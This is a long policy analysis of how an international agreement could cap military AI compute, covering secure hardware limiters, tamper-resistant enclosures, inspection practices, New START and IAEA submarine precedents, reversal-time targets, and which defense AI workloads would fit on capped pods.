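Inspection visits would matter less if each accelerator enforced the cap itself. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the accelerator in a closed case with a small secure processor beside it. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can block or encrypt it. The processor's design and programs are public, and it accepts a new program only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it.

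Most uses of the system involve checking workloads, but an exempted military would need only the simplest rule, a maximum cluster size.

1. By default, a chip exchanges data with other chips only at a very low speed.
2. The owner asks a set of chips to form a cluster.
3. The secure processors confirm that they all have the same list of members and that the members' combined computing speed is below the limit.
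4. Members can then exchange data at full speed, encrypted with keys that no other chip has. An outside chip may receive the data but cannot read it.
5. All other traffic leaves the cluster at the low speed.

Petrie and colleagues suggest measuring the low speed as an average over several days, so that an owner can move data quickly at the start and end of a job. At 1 megabit a second, a week's allowance is about 76 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, so large models would still need an exception. They also suggest letting owners return to this basic rule at any time, even if the other parties later adopt stricter rules. That would reassure a military that fears a rival's control over its chips, but it could also prevent the verifier from tightening the cap as training methods improve.

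Encryption is no longer a major obstacle. Petrie and colleagues estimated in 2024 that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power without dedicated circuits. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This encryption is meant to protect customers' data, and it could serve as a cap only if someone other than the owner controlled which chips receive keys.

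O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners that only an authority can raise. They warn that a host might route data through the server's main processor, though this would slow training. A few compromised chips could also carry averaged gradients between clusters. This second method is the greater danger, because a host with clusters of 16 might have to defeat only one enclosure per cluster instead of all 16.

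The enclosure has to prevent the owner from removing or bypassing the secure processor. In one design, a fine winding conductor surrounds the case, and sensors detect the change in its resistance or capacitance if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. A tamper-evident enclosure preserves signs of a break-in for inspectors to find later. A tamper-responding one also erases the secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

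Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification. A tamper response is necessary only if the enclosure must also guarantee what the chip will do in future. That guarantee would be valuable if a host expelled the inspectors, because staff could then remove ordinary limiters in an afternoon. But a military is unlikely to want computers that destroy themselves when a sensor fails or a bomb falls nearby.

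Tamper-responding enclosures already exist for small processors that protect secret keys. IBM and Private Machines sell devices certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-3, the highest level of an American security standard. An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it produces much more heat and has more connections. Petrie and colleagues calculate that conducting 700 watts through two centimetres of copper would make the chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the case. Liquid cooling inside the case might help. An enclosure around a whole server would be quicker to design but harder to maintain, and an attacker who got through it would reach several accelerators at once.

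Accelerator enclosures are still at an early stage. Petrie and colleagues mentioned a demonstration unit built from standard parts for less than $5,000, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A recruitment post by jonathan h says a company called TamperSec is developing enclosures meant to prevent changes as small as a few nanometres to AI chips. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, warned that existing protections have limits when an adversary has unlimited time with the hardware, as a state does with its own machines. Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete accelerator enclosure against such an adversary.

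Built-in protection would also arrive slowly. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027, but they estimate that protected chips would displace unprotected ones in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be faster. For example, a secure network card could replace the ordinary one, but an attacker could separate it from the accelerator more easily than built-in protection.

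### The case against trusted chips

Even an unbreakable enclosure is of little use unless both governments believe the secure processor inside does only what its designers say. Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to make advanced chips that two rival states can trust.

The main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The circuits and layout stay the same, and Cankaya calls the change nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Petrie and colleagues had suggested publishing the secure processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as a problem that still needs research, and a dopant change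 would not show up in the layout however many chips examiners scanned.

Arms control inspectors faced the same problem when they wanted an electronic device that could confirm an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead worked. The host feared the device would leak secrets, and the inspectors feared it would give false answers. According to Cankaya, three decades of research on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties produced only extremely simple chips. Commercial secure processors provide little assurance either, since researchers showed in 2025 that physical access was enough to defeat those of several makers.

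Cankaya proposes that each side trust only its own devices and that the two sides compare results. Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts in common. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. Either side can check it under a microscope, and the site can keep spares so that inspectors can take any part to a laboratory at short notice. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for recording a cluster's traffic, also avoids processors that both sides must trust.

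Both designs are for checking workloads, but the approach may suit a bandwidth cap even better because a limiter does so little. The host could encrypt all data before it enters a limiter built by the verifier. A second host device could then receive the output and retransmit it, which would remove any message hidden in the timing or the optical signal. The host's devices could not raise the speed as long as all data had to pass through the verifier's limiter.

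This arrangement needs guards, cameras and visits for as long as it operates, and it ends if the host expels the inspectors. Trusted chips might avoid both problems one day. Until someone shows that they can withstand attacks by a state, a verifier should treat secure processors and enclosures as extra obstacles to cheating, not as replacements for inspection.

### What inspectors learn at a classified site

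Inspectors learn about an agency's operations even if they never access its data. The number and type of chips show roughly how many requests the agency can process. Storage equipment suggests how much imagery or intercepted traffic it keeps, and the cables leaving the building may show how many other sites the building serves. Engineers install cooling for the largest load they expect, so spare cooling capacity can reveal plans for growth. Repeated visits also reveal changes, such as a sudden expansion that might indicate a new satellite or operation.

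A capable rival may know some of this already. Scher and Thiergart note that satellites can detect the construction of data centers and that thermal images may show whether they are running. But satellites may not be able to tell an AI data center from any other. An inspector could confirm what the building contains, and in a war that information could help an enemy choose targets.

Arms-control agreements deal with such problems through managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still let them check what the agreement covers. At a capped data center, escorts could lead inspectors along a fixed route so that they do not learn the building's full layout. Staff could switch off the pod, clear the room, and cover screens, labels and unrelated equipment. Inspectors could leave their phones outside and use instruments that both sides have checked. Their report could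 contain only the number of chips and cables, the highest speed through each limiter and the condition of the seals. Cankaya suggests that the host could also make spying harder by insisting on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

Shrouds can also hide violations, since a panel across the back of a rack could conceal a cable or a radio. The agreement would have to keep the limiter, every side of the pod, and the cables between them visible, and allow covers only elsewhere. A host could make this easier by putting its pods in an otherwise empty room, where the verifier's cameras would record little except metal cages and the occasional technician.

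Escorted visits take time to arrange, and a technician can unplug a cable in a minute, so a host that keeps inspectors waiting for a day can remove much of the evidence. Surprise visits are therefore less useful here than at an ordinary data center, and cameras and seals have to detect changes made during the delay. If the host will not allow live images to leave the site, the camera could store them in a sealed box for both sides to view together at the next visit, but a violation might then go unnoticed for months.

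## Converted bombers and submarine reactors: two arms-control precedents

A capped pool would leave military machines in service with one ability removed, and would exempt them from most inspection without losing track of them. Governments have tried both with nuclear hardware, and each arrangement has led to a long dispute. Under a treaty with Russia, the United States converted nuclear bombers and disabled submarine launch tubes, and Russian inspectors examined the results. The worldwide system of nuclear inspections has a clause that lets a state put uranium into submarine reactors, where normal inspection stops.

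### What the United States altered

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia came into force in February 2011. By February 2018, each country had to reduce its arsenal to 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, of which no more than 700 could be deployed. Launchers included missile silos, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers. Instead of scrapping a launcher, a country could convert it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons. The converted launcher no longer counted toward the limits, provided the other side could confirm the conversion.

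The original START treaty of 1991 was much stricter. To stop a submarine's tubes from counting, a shipyard had to cut out the whole missile section. New START let each country choose from several cheaper methods or develop its own. According to *New START controversies* (Podvig, 2018), this flexibility was partly a response to Russian complaints about the cost of the old procedures.

The US Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons and a box that connected it, blocked the switch's position with a plate, removed cable connectors and capped the loose wires. The bombers could still carry all their conventional weapons, as Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*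 emphasised.

The Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all. Podvig understands that the Navy removed the gas generators, which push the missile out of the tube, and bolted the covers shut. The other tubes still held nuclear missiles.

The treaty required the United States to exhibit the first converted item of each type and then make each converted bomber or submarine available for inspection for 30 days. Russian inspectors saw the first converted B-52H by the end of 2015, according to TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*. Each country could also make up to 18 inspections a year and use some of them to confirm that converted launchers had stayed converted. The Air Force commander in charge told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change would be visible from outside the aircraft. TWZ notes that a nuclear-capable B-52H today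 has a prominent antenna on each side of its rear fuselage.

### Russia's complaint

When the deadline arrived in February 2018, the United States announced that it had met the limits. The Russian Foreign Ministry objected that the United States had reached its total partly by excluding the 56 tubes and 41 bombers, according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*. The ministry said Russia "cannot confirm" that the changes had made them unfit for nuclear weapons. Those 97 launchers equaled 12 percent of the total the treaty allowed.

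The United States did not deny that it could reverse the changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States replied that the treaty did not require irreversible conversions and that it had followed rules Russia had accepted. American officials added that Russia could keep checking the tubes as long as the treaty was in force.

Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right about the tubes and suggested that the United States pour concrete into them. After reading the list of permitted procedures, which included removing a gas generator, Podvig considered Russia's case weaker but still partly valid. Acton and Vaddi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judge that the United States chose its method for the tubes in good faith but would probably have objected in much the same way in Russia's place.

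The treaty was compatible with both positions. It gave each side the right to confirm a conversion but set no standard for confirmation. If a procedure was unclear, the converting country had to demonstrate it, but the treaty did not require that the other side be convinced. An agreement on capped chips could avoid this problem by defining the test in advance, such as the highest data rate that inspectors measure through a pod's only connection, and by specifying who decides if the two sides interpret the result differently.

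The American reply also depended on inspections continuing. The two countries halted them in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. For almost six years, Russian inspectors could not check whether the bolts were still in place. Shortly before the suspension, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) still complained of an "illegitimate exclusion" of American weapons from the count. The dispute did not stop the two countries from extending the treaty in 2021, but it let Russia keep accusing the United States of non-compliance.

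### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, and the two governments had no replacement ready. Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, but on 17 February an American official told reporters he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. In April Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told Congress that no formal agreement constrained the two countries' nuclear forces.

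Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, describe a December 2024 law in which Congress allowed the Air Force to make its converted B-52s nuclear-capable again once the treaty expired. The law leaves the decision to the administration, but the work would have to begin within 30 days of the expiry and finish by the end of 2029. After the treaty lapsed, the Air Force told TWZ that it could restore the whole fleet if the president ordered it to.

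The Air Force has estimated the cost at about $4.5 million for some 30 aircraft, or $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 program called the work "relatively easy", but Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, expected it to cost "a great deal of money". Neither the Air Force nor Congress seems to have published how long one bomber would take. The original conversions took about a year and a half for all 41, so the deadline of almost four years probably has more to do with scheduling than with the difficulty of the work.

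The conversions were deliberately easy to reverse. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, called them "a hedge against future uncertainty" and expects that crews could put the missing parts back. A military that accepts capped computers will want a similar hedge in case its rival cheats, while the rival will want the cap to be as hard to undo as possible.

The restored bombers would also need weapons. A B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 that are still nuclear-capable have room for 920. Scappatura and Tanter estimate that about 500 missiles are assigned to them. Restoring 30 more bombers would add room for another 600 missiles without adding any missiles. The submarine tubes are a larger reserve, since FAS calculates that reactivating them could add 56 missiles with 448 warheads.

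Capped accelerators lack this second bottleneck. Once the owner removes the limiters, the chips are ready to train, and staff could have prepared the data and the training program months earlier on permitted machines.

### A military exemption from nuclear inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. These checks are known as safeguards. The treaty does not forbid every military use of uranium, and a submarine reactor is military without being a weapon. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, a document called INFCIRC/153, therefore provides an exemption with conditions:

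- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it will not use the material in a nuclear weapon.
- The two agree when, or in what circumstances, normal safeguards will not apply.
- The exemption lasts only while the material is in the military activity. Safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
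- The IAEA neither approves the military activity nor receives classified knowledge of it.

No state had completed such an arrangement when Australia began to seek one. In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that would give Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA (2023) confirmed that Article 14 of Australia's agreement, which follows the standard paragraph, permits such submarines if Australia first makes an arrangement with the agency.

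### Sealed reactors for Australia

The British and American governments plan to deliver each reactor as a complete, welded unit with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life. The fuel is highly enriched uranium of the kind used in weapons. To extract the uranium, Australia would have to cut the unit open, which would put the submarine out of service, and then process the fuel in a type of chemical plant it does not have and says it will not build.

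Sealing also makes the fuel hard to measure. The reactor's design is secret, so inspectors cannot open the unit to see how much uranium it contains. They can count the units, look for signs of cutting, and compare Australia's records with reports from the United Kingdom and the United States, which must report transfers of nuclear material to the IAEA.

The partners deny that this leaves a gap in the system. The UK government's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) promises that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight" and that the agency will be able to verify at every stage that Australia has diverted nothing. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna has told the IAEA's Board of Governors that, under an agreement between the three countries that took effect in January 2025, the suppliers cannot transfer any nuclear material until the arrangement is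 in place.

In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026), Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues that such programs "exploit critical weaknesses" in the treaty and its safeguards. Rauf expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it at 93 percent or more. A commentary on InDepthNews describes the planned arrangements as the "non-application of safeguards" and warns that they will set precedents for other states, possibly including Japan. The European Union has been milder, welcoming the information that Australia had given the agency (EEAS, *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, 2025).

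Both descriptions may be accurate, since paragraph 14 suspends normal safeguards but leaves room for other checks. How much the exemption weakens verification depends on those checks, which the IAEA and Australia are negotiating in private. Australia defended this secrecy in March 2026, when its Permanent Mission in Vienna told the Board that the IAEA has clear authority to negotiate in confidence with individual states and that attempts to interfere are a concern for everyone. The UK government's *Nuclear safeguards* (2025) says the Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board could reject it.

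Negotiators met again in Australia in March 2026 and were still in talks in June, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. One subject was how to define the material balance area, the zone for which the agency compares the material entering with the material leaving. On 18 November the Board discussed naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea as three separate items, according to the agenda in the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026). South Korea had joined the list a year earlier.

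Brazil is negotiating its own arrangement for a submarine it is developing at home. It plans to make the reactor and fuel itself, so no foreign supplier will deliver a sealed unit or keep a second set of records. Inspectors will have to follow the uranium through Brazilian plants until it becomes secret military fuel.

Australia's position is like that of a military buying accelerators in fixed sets from a foreign factory. An agreement between the United States and China would be closer to Brazil's case, because each country would probably fill its exempted pool with chips its own companies design.

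### Where the comparisons fail

Bombers, launch tubes and reactors are large, few in number and slow to rebuild. A single data center may contain more accelerators than the world has nuclear warheads, and a technician can carry one out by hand. Inspectors can find one disabled tube among 24 by sight, but they cannot tell a capped pod from an uncapped one without tracing its cables. The outside of the building also has no feature comparable to the B-52's antennas that would show whether the pods are capped.

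The bomber's nuclear equipment also served only nuclear missions, so technicians could remove it without affecting conventional ones. A chip, however, uses the same circuits for inference and training. The connection between pods is the closest equivalent to the bomber's switch, but restricting it would also hamper some permitted work.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are easy to see and have one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it has both peaceful and military uses.

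A B-52H whose nuclear switch was removed in 2016 is no closer to carrying nuclear weapons ten years later if nobody has modified it, but a capped pod becomes more capable as training methods improve, even if its hardware stays the same. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a pod that is too weak by a factor of nine today will be strong enough in two years. The cap could therefore stop working even if inspectors found every seal intact.

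In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude from the history of arms control that it also works best on weapons states can do without. The United States gave up the nuclear role of 41 bombers but kept dozens of other nuclear bombers, along with its missiles and submarines. A government that believes the best AI model will decide the next war has no comparable reserve, and may think even a well-designed cap gives up too much.

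### Reversal time as a design target

The dispute over the launch tubes was about whether the United States could reverse the conversion. Almost any conversion can be reversed with enough money, so the more useful measure is reversal time, which is how long the owner would take to regain the forbidden ability after deciding to undo a restriction. Other states are safe if they can notice and respond in less time than that. The IAEA already plans ordinary inspections on a similar principle, visiting more often where a state could quickly turn its material into a weapon.

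With chips, the owner has to restore the hardware and then complete a training run. Both delays count, so the requirement is

time to restore the links + time to train > time to notice + time to respond.

If other states took up to a week to notice and 90 days to agree on a response, they would need up to 97 days in all. The table shows how much of that time the hardware must provide under the draft agreement's efficiency assumptions.

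| Chips in the pool | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Restoring the links must take | Run on the scale of Grok 4 | Restoring the links must take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 85 days | 16 years | no minimum |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 96 days | 19 months | no minimum |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 97 days | 59 days | 38 days |

With a pool of 10,000 chips, a cap that staff could remove in an afternoon would still give ample warning of a run on the scale of Grok 4, because the training takes a long time, but almost no warning of a smaller run at the draft's ceiling. With a pool ten times as large, the cap would need to hold for more than a month even against the Grok 4-scale run. Limiting the pool's size can therefore partly replace making the cap hard to remove.

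These requirements rise every year. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds, 100,000 chips could train a model as good as Grok 4 in about 20 days, and restoring the links would have to take 77 days instead of 38.

Rewiring a large pool takes time, but not enough to rely on. A pool of 100,000 chips in pods of 16 has 6,250 pods, which 50 teams could reconnect in about nine weeks at two pods per team per day. The owner could finish sooner by hiring more teams or stopping after the first thousand pods. Restricting parts would be a more reliable way to delay the owner. Gunzinger's remark about putting components back implies that the Air Force could still get them. An agreement on chips could require the owner to destroy its fast switches and cables in front of inspectors and could limit the stock of replacements. The owner would then have to order thousands of specialised parts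 before it could reconnect the pool, and other states might detect the orders.

Late detection would also do more damage than it does with bombers. If the United States restored its B-52s and later signed a new treaty, technicians could take the switches out again. But a trained model can be copied to other machines, and restoring the cap would not remove those copies. Daley similarly writes that detecting a run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

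### Exempt from inspection but still counted

New START removed converted launchers from its limits altogether, which caused much of Russia's resentment. Podvig instead proposed counting the disabled tubes as non-deployed launchers, which would have kept them in the total of 800. FAS's *The Aftermath* explains that the treaty limited non-deployed launchers to prevent a sudden expansion. An AI agreement could likewise set a separate ceiling for capped chips, based on what they could do without the cap. A military could then choose what to run on them, but could not build up an unlimited reserve of computing power by calling it capped.

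Paragraph 14 offers a model for the exemption. The state would declare the number and type of chips in its pool, much as it declares the quantity and composition of exempt uranium, but inspectors would not learn what the chips were used for. The exemption would cover a chip only while it stayed in a capped pod. A chip removed for repair, sale or civilian use would fall under the ordinary rules again, and a missing chip would count as a possible violation even though inspectors had never been entitled to see what it ran.

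Chips would be easier to supervise than submarine fuel in one respect. A data center stays in one place, and inspectors can count its chips every year. A submarine reactor may stay sealed for decades and spend months at a time at sea, so the IAEA may have to wait most of the reactor's life to measure the remaining fuel. But the number of chips that would be dangerous falls as AI methods improve, while the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

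The AUKUS partners' rule that Australia receives no nuclear material until its arrangement with the IAEA is in place would also be worth copying. Under an AI agreement, the chips could stay switched off until inspectors had confirmed the caps. If the agreement granted the exemption first and left the details for later, a military could run uncapped machines for as long as the talks lasted, and Australia's talks had already gone on for years by June 2026.

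## What military and intelligence work would fit on capped machines

A military will accept an exemption for capped machines only if it can do most of its work on them. Defense agencies use AI hardware for different jobs, and a cap that has no effect on one job may rule out another. The examples below are American because the United States publishes more about its defense AI programs than China does.

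The table assumes three caps: 1 gigabit per second on the link out of each pod, one rack per pod (72 accelerators, or about 180 H100-equivalents), and 10^24 FLOP a year for the whole pool.

| Work | Bandwidth cap | Cluster-size cap | Operations cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants and agents for staff | Little effect | Little effect | Severe |
| Imagery and targeting | Moderate, because video needs thinning out first | Little effect | Severe |
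| Intercepted signals and cyber operations | Little effect on text and speech, severe for raw radio | Little effect | Severe |
| AI on drones and vehicles | None | None | Hard to meter |
| Adapting models to classified data | None within a pod | Limits the size of the model | Little effect |
| Training large new models | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Physical simulation | Severe | Severe | Severe |

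### Assistants for a million users

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for office work. The department has since added ChatGPT and Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million people had used the portal by September 2026, about half a million of them almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher official figure.

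Most of this work is unclassified and could run on monitored civilian machines. But officials told Harper they will also put frontier models on the department's secret and top-secret networks, which would need exempted machines.

Suppose a million people on those networks each receive 20,000 tokens of output a day, or about 15,000 words. Together they need

1,000,000 × 20,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 230,000 tokens a second.

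At the 100,000 tokens a second that Lucid Computing expects from its rack, two or three racks can handle the average load. If everyone works the same eight hours, the peak is three times the average and takes seven racks. At two bytes a token, the average text output is less than half a megabyte a second, which four links of 1 megabit a second could carry.

The draft agreement's definition of a cluster would be more of a problem. Sixteen H100s cannot hold a model of 6 trillion weights, so a military that wanted the largest models would need pods the size of a rack. A cap on total operations would be the biggest problem. If the model uses 400 billion weights per token, as Lucid Computing assumes, generating the output alone would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day and reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in two months.

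Agents could raise these numbers a great deal. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as search engines and databases. Defense staff had created 100,000 of them by April 2026, though access is uneven. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a commercial assistant at home did the work of four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. Demand will probably grow as such restrictions go away.

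If 100,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would need 50 racks for writing. If they also read ten tokens for each one written, they would read 50 million tokens a second, which would take about 220 more racks at the corrected chip speed. Most of this reading is rereading that Lucid Computing's random router makes necessary, so the router could make agents need about five times as much hardware.

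It would also enlarge the pool, and a larger pool is more dangerous if its owner ever removes the limiters. The 270 racks amount to almost 50,000 H100-equivalents.

### Imagery and targeting

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports an official's statement that it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. That is about 340 a day. Even if the models wrote 10 million tokens about each target, they would produce only 40,000 tokens a second, less than half of one rack's output. The hardware such a system needs therefore depends mainly on how much sensor data the models process and very little on the number of targets.

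If a model processes one frame a second from each of 10,000 cameras on drones and aircraft, and each frame becomes 250 tokens, it must read 2.5 million tokens a second, which would require 11 racks. At 30 frames a second, the same cameras would require more than 300 racks.

Video is also the first kind of work for which the bandwidth cap matters. A compressed video stream takes perhaps 5 megabits a second, so a pod limited to 1 megabit a second could not receive one. A rack limited to 1 gigabit a second could receive 200 streams, although it has enough computing power to examine one frame a second from each of 900 streams.

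An ordinary computer can solve this by reducing the video before it reaches the pod. It can pick one frame a second from each camera and compress it to about 50 kilobytes. The 1-gigabit link can then carry frames from 2,500 cameras, more than the rack can handle. A 1-megabit link could carry frames from two.

Single images are easier to transfer. A 1-gigabyte satellite picture takes eight seconds to arrive at 1 gigabit a second, but more than two hours at 1 megabit a second. That delay would be acceptable for analysts studying a building site but too long for a crew looking for a mobile missile launcher. An agreement with the tighter limit would therefore need a separate, higher limit for inbound data, which Scher and Thiergart's idea of different limits in each direction would permit.

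### Intercepted signals and cyber operations

Compressed telephone speech takes about 12 kilobits a second, so a link of 1 megabit a second can carry about 80 calls at once for a model to transcribe and translate. But a receiver that records 100 megahertz of raw radio spectrum at ordinary precision produces about 3.2 gigabits a second, over three times the looser cap. Agencies would have to separate the individual signals on other equipment near the antenna and send the pod only the ones they wanted to examine.

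The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, requests $500 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) for projects that include automating cyber operations and intelligence reports. The document does not specify the hardware. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a network mostly exchanges text with ordinary computers, which run the tools, so caps on bandwidth or cluster size should not hamper it much.

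Cyber units might also want to improve their agents by reinforcement learning on practice networks. A single pod could do this for any model whose training state fits in its memory.

### Drones, vehicles and containers

The same budget requests $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, including $4.5 billion for what the Department of War calls collaborative autonomy. A drone's chip has to be small and light and run on a battery, which already limits its computing power more than an agreement would. If each chip had 1 percent of an H100's speed, it would take 1,600 drones to match the computing power of one 16-H100 cluster, and they would be connected only by radio.

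Inspectors would still struggle to check AI-enabled weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules for these weapons as the hardest to verify of the several kinds of agreement they compare. They call the prospects "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. These ratings concern detailed rules about how weapons behave, which a limit on training does not need. An agreement could leave weapons alone as long as each contains only a small chip and nobody collects thousands of those chips in one building.

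A computer in a shipping container sits between the drone and the data center. The budget includes "modular, containerized tactical compute", and James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper that the department wants computing power in its priority regions and close to the fighting. A container with one rack would work well as a pod, but inspectors cannot follow it into a war zone.

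Inspectors could seal the limiter inside the container before it leaves and check the seals when it returns. While the container was away, its owner could break the seals and connect it by satellite. Even 100 megabits a second would be enough for joint training with other sites, so the agreement would have to limit how many containers are away at one time. Ten racks hold about 1,800 H100-equivalents. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, they would need around nine years for a training run on the scale of Grok 4 but only a week for one of 10^24 FLOP.

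### Teaching a model classified material

A general model hasn't been trained on last month's satellite pictures or the layout of a secret base. The simplest way to supply this information is to put the relevant documents in the request, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is inference, and until recently it was the only use of classified data that the Pentagon had allowed, according to The Decoder.

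The department now wants to train models on classified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a plan for AI companies to train separate military copies of their models in a secure data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Mazol told Harper that the department can't use commercial sites to train on a classified data set.

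A capped rack could do much of the military and intelligence work. For example, an agency might adapt a model that uses 400 billion weights per token to 10 billion tokens of secret text, about as much as 75,000 long books. This would take at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which one rack running at 40 percent of its top speed would finish in less than two days. With LoRA, the rack could adapt a model nearly as large as the largest it can run.

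That run is larger than 10^22 FLOP, so the draft agreement would require approval from inspectors. An agency could hardly ask for approval without explaining what it was teaching the model. The exemption would have to waive this rule inside capped pods, even though the host might use the waiver for something else.

Small separate adaptations may suit the agencies anyway. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model trained on classified data and used across the whole department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget. If each group of cleared users had its own pod and its own set of LoRA changes, the model could not give one group's secrets to another. A single large model trained on everything would carry that risk and would also need a large training cluster.

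### The training center the Pentagon wants

The Pentagon is planning to build what a training limit would forbid. It is requesting $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, including a "strategic training core", and complains that its current GPU clusters are inefficient because they are fragmented and disconnected. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the AI Arsenal initiative, which would spend $29.5 billion on secure data centers at several sites and the AI supercomputers to fill them.

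At the price Epoch AI estimates for the New Carlisle data center, $29.5 billion would buy nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents. Connected in a single cluster, those chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days. Congress may not provide the money, and the department would spread the chips over several sites and use many of them for inference. But a military with such plans will see capped pods as a return to the fragmented clusters it is trying to replace.

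Fragmentation does little harm to inference, and central purchasing and shared software would also work with capped pods. The military would lose the ability to train a large model by itself.

A pod of 16 H100s could still train small models. In a week, it could train a model of 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, using about 10^22 FLOP. That is ample for many specialised jobs, such as recognising vehicles in radar images or sorting radio signals.

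### How new models would reach the pods

Users of capped machines could get their large models from civilian companies, much as they do now. A company would train a model at a monitored site, where inspectors could check that the run complied with the agreement. The company would then give the weights to the military, which would load them into its pods and adapt them to secret data there. Inspectors would not need a copy of the weights, and they would learn nothing about the adaptation.

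Loading the weights, the last step before adaptation, is slow. At 1 megabit a second, six terabytes take about 18 months, so pods under the tighter cap would need Scher and Thiergart's timed switch, open only to inbound data.

The Pentagon already runs models that others trained. Palantir hosted Anthropic's Claude inside secure military networks, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The change took longer than this suggests. The Pentagon set a six-month deadline for removing Claude from its classified networks, and in September 2026 an official told Vincent that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved.

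That dispute is also the best argument against relying on outside suppliers. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and started to replace its models. A military that could train its own models would not have to negotiate such terms.

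But the military could replace the supplier and keep using the copies it already had in the meantime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Vincent that the mistake was depending on a single model, and that the main remedy was to have several. An agreement would still allow that. Unlike an expiring licence, it also would not let a rival switch off a model already in a pod.

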